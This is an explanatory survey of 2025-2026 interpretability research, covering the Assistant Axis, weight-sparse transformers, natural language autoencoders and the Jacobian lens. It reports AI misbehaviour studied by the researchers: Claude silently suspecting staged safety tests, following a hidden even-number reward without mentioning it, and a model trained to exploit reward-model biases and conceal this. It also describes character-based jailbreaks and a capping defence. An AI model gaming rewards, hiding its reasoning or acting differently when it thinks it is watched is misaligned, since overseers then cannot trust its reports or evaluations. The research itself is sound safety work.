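In the 1B model, only memory management had a clear circuit, with a gap of 0.27. Circuits for writing and reading became detectable in the 4B model, the same order as in Qwen3. Because the suite covers every model size, the researchers could make this comparison without training anything for the second model family. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also builds on the suite to study how further training changes a model.

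### The Assistant Axis

To illustrate Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind switched on a set of "pirate" features in Gemma. The model's response changed from explaining that it had no personal preferences to declaring a love of plundering for treasure. In January 2026, Anthropic published research on a more general version of this change. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to play a character, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for a direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to that character. Christina Lu and one co-author did the work through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program. Lindsey, who had led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also a co-author.

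The team used three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another language model judged whether each reply played the role, and the team discarded those that did not. It averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for the model's normal replies.

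The axis is the average activation in normal replies minus the average of the vectors for roles that the model had fully adopted:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Assistant}} - \text{mean}(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{role}})$$

The difference in means outscored Gemma Scope features at steering in AxBench. Anyone with a model's activations can compute it without an autoencoder.

Lu and colleagues also got a consistent result from a method that doesn't single out the assistant, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants, and the assistant lay near the evaluators and consultants. The ordering of roles along this direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

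When the team steered Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. It also made a base model describe itself more often as a therapist or consultant and less often as having a religious purpose, so chat training seems to build on characters already present in the base model.

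The team then tracked the models' positions in long conversations, with other language models playing the users. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness moved them away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt. Harmful replies were more common far from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between the position in one turn and harmful answers in the next. But a distant position did not always mean harmful behavior, since angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant.

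### Capping the activations

Constant steering would push every reply in the same direction. Activation capping acts only when the model has drifted too far. If **h** is an activation, **v** is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest allowed position on it, then

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ is the activation's position on the axis, and τ is a lower limit on that position, despite being called a cap. If **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1, the activation (2, 1) has the position 2.0 and stays as it is. The activation (1, 0) has the position 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so the method adds 0.4 × **v** and gets (1.24, 0.32), whose position is exactly 1. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis doesn't change.

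Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 recorded replies, and they report that this is roughly the normal assistant's average position. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The rate of harmful replies to 1,100 prompts with character-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly.

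The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three uncapped models, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful replies about 26% to 35% of the time. The team chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the figures look somewhat better than they would on new tests. It did not test a frontier model or one trained to reason at length, and it used simulated users in its conversations.

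Anthropic released the code and transcripts, and Neuronpedia published a demonstration with normal and capped copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Visitors can replay the team's conversations or write their own and compare the answers. In one of the team's examples, a simulated user becomes isolated and then expresses suicidal thoughts. The normal model fails to recognize the emergency and encourages the user, while the capped model responds to the distress and suggests turning to other people. Chanin and colleagues asked visitors to try to break the capped model, which they called "not unbreakable of course", and to share what they found. Volunteers could therefore test the method on kinds of conversation the researchers had not considered.

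### A model with most of its weights at zero

The Assistant Axis, like an autoencoder, is a way to study an already-trained model. OpenAI tried to train a model that would be easier to study. Anthropic had tried this years earlier, without success, by limiting how many neurons were active at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead. Leo Gao had also led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders.

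The team trained the models only on Python code. A weight is the strength of one connection. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights in each of the model's tables to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the team searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct answer. On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth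 the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team removed only a task's circuit, the model did much worse on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the main components' 41 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching mark.

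A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this account is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. With invented numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. Among 40 tokens, two brackets average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The real model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. The graphs and labels described so far rarely led to a prediction this specific about new inputs.

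### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team does not expect the method to produce a frontier model, and suggests building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms to look for in other models.

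The team also trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one at every layer. When researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These two experiments used a four-layer model, so they establish little about large ones.

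In the circuits for more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the team thinks the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task first.

### The visualizer and Weightpedia

OpenAI released the weights of all its sparse models, along with the circuits and the code for displaying them. Outsiders can therefore repeat the measurements, which they couldn't do with GPT-4, although the original training text isn't public.

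In April 2026, Neuronpedia published a visualizer, made with OpenAI, for the Python model. It covers only the MLP layers and shows which parts of the residual stream each neuron reads from and writes to. The existing labelling method produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", so Lin and colleagues wrote one for Python that produces labels like "for loop and its iterable". They also label a neuron's positive and negative values separately, since both carry meaning in this model. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted". The page carries a warning that the work "has not yet been fully validated", and Lin and colleagues advise caution before using it for research.

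Arnau Marin-Llobet of Harvard and Stefan Heimersheim went down to single weights. Their site, Weightpedia, is an outside project that tries to state when each weight in OpenAI's model matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions that might pick out those tokens. To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, then everywhere except where it was false:

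$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{true}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{false}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

L₀ is the original model's loss, and L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A function had to score at least 0.75 and be true on no more than half of all tokens, since a description broader than that would explain almost any weight.

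For instance, one weight in OpenAI's model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". The function chosen for this weight had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The researchers then tested each function on ten new texts and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if the average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
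| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover sampled nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. Almost everything that looked interpretable in the ordinary models failed on new text, as the drop between the columns shows. The absolute figures depend on the method. Changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

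Most of the successful functions check for one particular token or its neighbour. They cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may miss weights with more abstract roles. The functions also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, a limit OpenAI acknowledged for its neuron explanations in 2023.

Researchers still disagree about whether the circuits show how a sparse model works. Gao and colleagues concede that fixing the rest of the model at its average values is an imperfect test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by Drori, who trained the pair of story models. A search for the smallest part of a model that can do a task could find one that works in isolation even though the full model does the task another way.

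## May 2026: Anthropic releases natural language autoencoders

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Earlier autoencoders and attribution graphs produce features that researchers still have to interpret. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains NLAs and applies them to Claude. Fraser-Taliente devised the method as an Anthropic Fellow. Kantamneni had worked on the study in which Gemma Scope features failed to improve on ordinary probes. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

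### Training the pair

Anthropic calls the model that describes activations the activation verbalizer and the model that rebuilds them the activation reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, whose activations they are meant to explain, and the target model itself never changes.

The researchers run the target on some text, record the activation at one layer and one token, and scale it to length 1. They then give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. They replace the embedding of a placeholder token in this prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor receives only this description. It consists of the target's layers up to the one under study, plus a learned linear step that turns its final activation into a guess at the original activation.

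If **x** is the original activation, **x̂** the rebuilt one and **x̄** the average activation, the team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads hundreds of thousands of text snippets, each cut off at a random point, and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list when given the activation from the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the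 list. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus has no access to the activations, so the warm start trains the verbalizer on Opus's predictions of what they might contain.

The main training stage uses reinforcement learning because words can't be adjusted in small steps, as ordinary training would require. For the open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training makes a description more likely if its error is below the group's average and less likely otherwise. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start. The pairs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

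Suppose that a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, which names no king, produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). With invented numbers, three descriptions might do as follows:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Against the group average of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about Korean history | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.13 | 0.21 better |
| The text mentions King Jungjong | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.26 better |
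| The text is a baking recipe | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.46 worse |

The false statement about a king gets the highest reward because the reconstructor has learned that texts about this king produce activations like this one. Training penalizes descriptions that are far off, like the recipe, but the description is never compared with the passage to calculate the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* bases its main objection on this missing comparison. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them.

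Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected two other problems. The verbalizer might copy out the source text, or it might develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. Descriptions sometimes quote the text, but at under 500 tokens they are too short to copy all of it. To check for a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions had become garbled while the FVE kept rising.

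### Experiments on Claude

The researchers repeated a test from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model completes a rhyming couplet about a carrot, on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer's description mentioned rabbits and habits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Opus's activation at the line break. Opus then ended the couplet with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it shows that the description had picked up something Opus used.

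In the most convincing case, the descriptions helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and Opus still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that Opus had learned from faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

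In another case, a rigged calculator gave 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The team generally advises using NLAs to get an idea of what happened and then testing that idea with another method.

The researchers also gave Opus a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common. Neither word names a number, so the edit can't have worked just by making a particular number more likely. The behavior is fragile, and the team reports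 that it does not seem to appear in Opus through Anthropic's public API.

### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Anthropic tests new models in staged situations, such as one in which Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but a suspicion it doesn't write down would go unnoticed. In one such test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and mentioned no suspicion, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

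To measure this, the team took 50 random tokens from Opus's side of each conversation, had the verbalizer describe each one, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. A single positive judgement was enough to count the conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement, gives these rates:

| Conversations | Counted as aware of a test |
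|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding conversations, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never voiced a suspicion. Two of 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

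Counting a conversation when the judge flags just one of 50 tokens could produce many false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, about 40% of ordinary conversations would count. The low rates on real conversations rule out errors on that scale, at least for ordinary text. The method can also miss suspicions. On the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than Opus openly voiced it, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant passage.

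Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believes it is in a test, so the team changed things that should affect that belief. Steering Opus towards a direction for being tested raised the measured rate of this belief on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. The steering result is stronger evidence because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and may itself recognize a benchmark from cues in the activation, which a realistic rewrite also removes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They recommend using the rates only to compare conditions, not as the probability that Claude believes it is in a test.

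### The auditing game

The team then tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from the systems that rate answers during training, and to hide this. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and could use different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if Claude Opus 4.6 judged that it had found the motive behind the model's odd behavior.

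Agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models. The team had trained the NLA only on ordinary text, not on the invented documents.

The gap is large, but an auditor would still fail about six times out of seven. The test was also easier than a real audit in several ways. The NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, where an earlier Anthropic study had found features for these biases. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, it never mentioned reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented documents, and it may have drawn on that directly.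 This matters less to an auditor, who only needs to get the information, than to someone who wants to know what an activation contains.

When agents could search the pretraining text, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and NLAs gave no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found, but they helped the agents connect those behaviors to one cause.

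### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released its training code and trained pairs for four open-weight models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It did not release the pairs for Claude, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that it did not release its evaluation code either.

| Result | Model | Can outsiders check it? |
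|---|---|---|
| Rhyme planning, Russian replies, calculator | Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| Signs of suspecting a test | Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| Auditing game | Altered Claude 3.5 Haiku | No |
| Reconstruction accuracy | The four open-weight models | Yes |
| Share of false statements | The four open-weight models | Yes, but not Anthropic's figures for Claude |

Anyone who wants a pair for another model has to train the pair themselves. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using a pair is also slow, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Describing a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical.

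Neuronpedia hosts the NLA pairs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Visitors can chat with the model and read descriptions of the tokens they choose. They can also edit the model's reply, for example by changing a cat to a dog, and see how the description changes (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). By default, the API allows each user 120 requests an hour, each for descriptions of up to 16 tokens. The site accepts pairs trained by other people. Lin and Chanin also asked researchers for tests of NLAs that are hard to game.

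Decode Research also tried giving the verbalizer an input it was not trained on, the direction of a single autoencoder feature from Gemma 3 27B instead of an activation. Sometimes the description matched the texts on which the feature was most active and the label that another model had written. This could be cheaper than ordinary automatic labelling, which needs example texts and often a frontier model. Lin and Chanin warn that their test was unscientific and that they don't know why the method works. They also tried two ways of scoring existing labels. Using the reconstructor to turn a label into an activation and comparing that with the feature's direction worked poorly. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text, particularly its last paragraph, worked somewhat better.

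Other groups tried using one pair on more than one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair trained on one model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates activations from other models into those of Qwen2.5 7B and then uses Anthropic's released pair unchanged. A classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations was 95.3% accurate on Qwen, 88.2% to 94.4% accurate on the translated activations of the models used to build the translation, and 84.9% accurate on those of a further model, OLMo.

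### Invented details

NLA descriptions often include details that are not in the text, which researchers call confabulation. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", though the prompt contained nothing like it. For a text about Korean historical records, another named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the subject of the text, as both of these are.

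Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims in the descriptions against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. A claim that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether any single claim was true.

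Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur, check facts against the text and look for support from another method. These rules come from claims about the text, which can be checked. Applying them to claims about what the model is thinking assumes that they work there too, even though those claims can't be checked against the text. A bias in the verbalizer could also make a false claim recur across tokens.

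### Tests by outside researchers

Zhang and Turner, who worked in MATS, tested how much a pair depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train several pairs for Qwen2.5 7B on a fifth of the documents. For one pair, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, because the sentence took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. For another pair, they had Claude write only false statements about each text.

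| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair trained on false statements reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary pair, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary pair less truthful. The pair trained on false statements may have done well partly because Claude quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to lie, and the description's final paragraph, which concerns those words, matters most for reconstruction. A pair trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner note that they used a small, older model and little data, and that the Opus 4.6 pair makes far more true claims than theirs despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

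Lek and colleagues examined all four released pairs. They had a language model answer questions about the original text using only the description. They had another model split each description into claims and check them against the text that led up to the activation.

| Target model | Accuracy on topic, grammar and similar questions | Picks the true continuation out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
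|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are therefore informative, but most of their claims are unsupported. Some of these claims may be predictions about later text, which the checker couldn't find in the earlier text. The accuracy figures are close to those Anthropic reported for Claude. When Lek and colleagues trained pairs for three models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in its Claude pairs, though the writing got worse. The two teams used different models and checks, and without the Claude pairs nobody outside Anthropic can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

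Two studies disagree about which words the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen pair. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, which Dingeto calls a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. The reconstructor seemed to rely on the gist rather than on specific claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong forum post, reports the opposite for a pair trained on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider on Anthropic's released pairs. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Changing one name among many may do little harm even if replacing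 all of them at once does a lot. Dingeto also found that edits which change more than the intended claim greatly exaggerate its importance.

Dingeto also found private codes, which Anthropic had looked for without success. In small artificial tasks, where the true content of each activation is known, all five pairs trained in the standard way developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, it relied far less on the false wording but still used the true claims. These were toy models, and Anthropic's paraphrasing tests are evidence against a strong code in its own pairs, but outsiders can run the same test on the pairs Anthropic released.

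### Rewarding truth as well as reconstruction

The simplest remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. The LessWrong post describes adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the text. That share rose from 12.4% to 41.7% over 800 training steps, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. Language-model judges preferred the descriptions from the new training 83.6% of the time, but had shown little preference between descriptions from before and after the standard training. The reward counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can also earn it by copying words from the text.

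Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful description. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise using the description. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the reconstructor can now use "left or right" to determine that the activation points right. Across three models, this kept most of the gain in informativeness with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

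Dingeto's solution requires changing the target model. Components added during training reward the model for keeping chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read, so researchers can check an NLA's claims against the probe. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the added training raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats. The check only covers facts chosen beforehand, so it loses the main attraction of NLAs, which is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

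In Anthropic's own follow-up, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3 8B instead of one, along with a summary of earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with no meaningful loss on other tests except lower sensitivity to steering. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

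Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the FVE kept rising, but the descriptions became less accurate about when a book was written and less likely to mention the technique behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that details that help the reconstructor replace details that help an auditor.

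### What a description adds to the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conceded that a model that read the original text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing looked for tasks on which it wouldn't. They asked Qwen3 8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. Its activations evidently held information that it didn't give when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the NLA's advantage here may hold only when the model under study is weak.

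The descriptions did not help predict how a model would behave under different conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor reads a conversation and estimates whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The predictor can make up to five calls to an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. Bazzani and Mossing, describing what appears to be the same study, report that none of these tools improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

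## June to November 2026: the Jacobian lens, attention heads and a return to neurons

On July 6, 2026, two months after it released natural language autoencoders, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a much simpler way to put activations into words. The lens has one matrix per layer. It multiplies an activation by that layer's matrix to produce a ranked list of words that the activation pushes the model towards saying, immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to argue that Claude keeps a small set of concepts available for many purposes at once, much as some neuroscientists think the brain does. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire returned to an even simpler unit, the neuron. He reported that most neurons in the language models he had checked have one main meaning,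 and that the field, himself included, had been wrong to give up on them.

### How the lens works

The J-lens builds on the logit lens, which Cywiński and colleagues had used to look for secret words in Gemma. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. This works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers represent concepts along different directions, so the logit lens often returns words that make no sense there.

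Gurnee and colleagues instead measured what the remaining layers do to an activation. If the activation at layer ℓ and token t changes slightly, the final activations at that token and at later tokens change too. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, and the lens for a layer is an average of many Jacobians:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

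The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text, every token t in them, and every token t' from t onwards. To read an activation, researchers compute

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into token scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

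Suppose that activations have two numbers and that, in the final layer, the first raises the score of "spider" and the second raises the score of "web". A middle-layer activation is (0.5, 2), and the averaged Jacobian has the rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1). Raising the activation's second number by 0.1 would then raise the final layer's first number by 0.09 on average. Leaving out the rescaling, the two lenses give these scores:

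| | "spider" | "web" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.5 | 2 |
| J-lens | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 |

The logit lens returns "web" because it decodes the middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last layer. The J-lens corrects for the difference.

The team averaged over many prompts because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that one text. Including later tokens also matters. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it recalls basketball at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In the team's comparisons, a version of the lens that counted only the next token scored just slightly better than the logit lens.

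An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's eventual output, so the matrix reflects what usually follows from an activation as well as what the activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with a hidden intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step. They still find the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable than the J-lens in earlier layers.

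### Changing a spider into an ant

The paper's best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. At intermediate layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers then changed the activation. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. They worked out how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts:

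$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V\big(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c}\big), \qquad \mathbf{c} = V^{+}\mathbf{h}$$

V holds the two directions, V⁺ (its pseudoinverse) gives the two amounts **c**, and σ swaps those amounts. If "spider" and "ant" were the first two axes of a three-number activation, (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). The third number, which stands for everything else, would not change. After the swap, Sonnet answered 6.

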